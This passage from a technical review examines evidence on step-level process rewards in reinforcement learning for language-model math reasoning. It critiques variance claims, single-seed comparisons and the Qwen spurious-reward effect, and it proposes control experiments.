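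In the Qwen3-0.6B experiments, the benefit of step scores depended on the scorer's accuracy. GRPO with outcome rewards alone averaged 14.5%. Adding GAE advantages from an implicit PRM lowered the average to 13.3%, and the DPO version lowered it to 14.0%, while IPVRM raised it to 16.3%. All three runs with step scores used the same policy update. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the weaker scorers did slightly better than outcome rewards, at 4.5% compared with 4.2%, so an inaccurate scorer does not always make the policy worse.

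### Smoother curves and measured variance

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME has lower variance than outcome-only training, but they base this on curves of the training reward, averaged over ten steps. Their claim that prompt filtering lowers variance is based on the same kind of curve. They do not measure gradient variance, which is how much the policy updates vary, and neither do the other papers. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* derives its argument about reference models from a formula for importance weights and supports it with test accuracy. *RL Tango* plots accuracy during training, and Wu and colleagues plot response length and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are.

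A smoother reward curve can have other causes. When a policy's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the variance of the pass/fail reward for a single rollout falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which makes the curve smoother. A policy that has stopped exploring and writes nearly identical responses to each prompt also produces less varied updates.

Researchers could measure the variance directly, without a full training run, by keeping one policy fixed, drawing many independent batches of rollouts for the same prompts, and computing the update from each batch with and without step rewards. Comparing the spread of the updates relative to their average in the two cases would show how much noise the step rewards remove. To check for bias, they could compare the average update with step rewards to a precise outcome-only estimate from thousands of rollouts.

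### Single runs and the Qwen problem

The main comparisons in these papers appear to use one training run per method. Testing on more problems, or sampling eight answers to each as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* does, reduces the error in measuring one trained policy but does not show how much results would vary between runs with different random seeds. PRIME's 5-point lead on MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2.7 points from sampling error alone, if the two sets of answers are independent, and variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty.

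The choice of model also complicates the comparison. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with rewards for correct answers. Rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The paper suggests that training can bring out useful behaviors the Qwen model already had, such as working through a problem in code.

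This finding mainly affects claims about improvement over the starting model. Outcome-only training on the same model benefits from the same effect, so comparing PRIME with it removes some of the problem. PRIME and *RL Tango* also fine-tuned their models on worked answers before reinforcement learning, which may have already brought out some of those habits.

Step rewards could still reinforce the model's existing behavior more than outcome rewards do, without identifying good steps. This explanation is especially plausible for SPRO because its step advantage pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved. PRIME's small gains on Qwen and lack of gains on Llama also fit this explanation, although the low success rates on Llama could also explain these results. Setlur and colleagues' gains on Gemma models are evidence that accurate progress rewards can help outside the Qwen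 family.

A simple control would be to shuffle the step scores among a prompt's rollouts while leaving the checker's marks unchanged. The rewards would keep roughly the same size and spread but lose their connection to particular steps. If the policy improved just as much, the gain would not come from better credit assignment.

Experiments with larger models have not yet resolved this question. Wu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with SPRO, and its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 45.8% in 200 steps, but they report no GRPO run for comparison. PRIME's 32-billion-parameter run also lacks such a comparison. The largest policy that researchers have compared with outcome-reward training is Setlur and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose verifier stayed fixed. The largest policies in such comparisons that used an updated reward model have 8 billion parameters.
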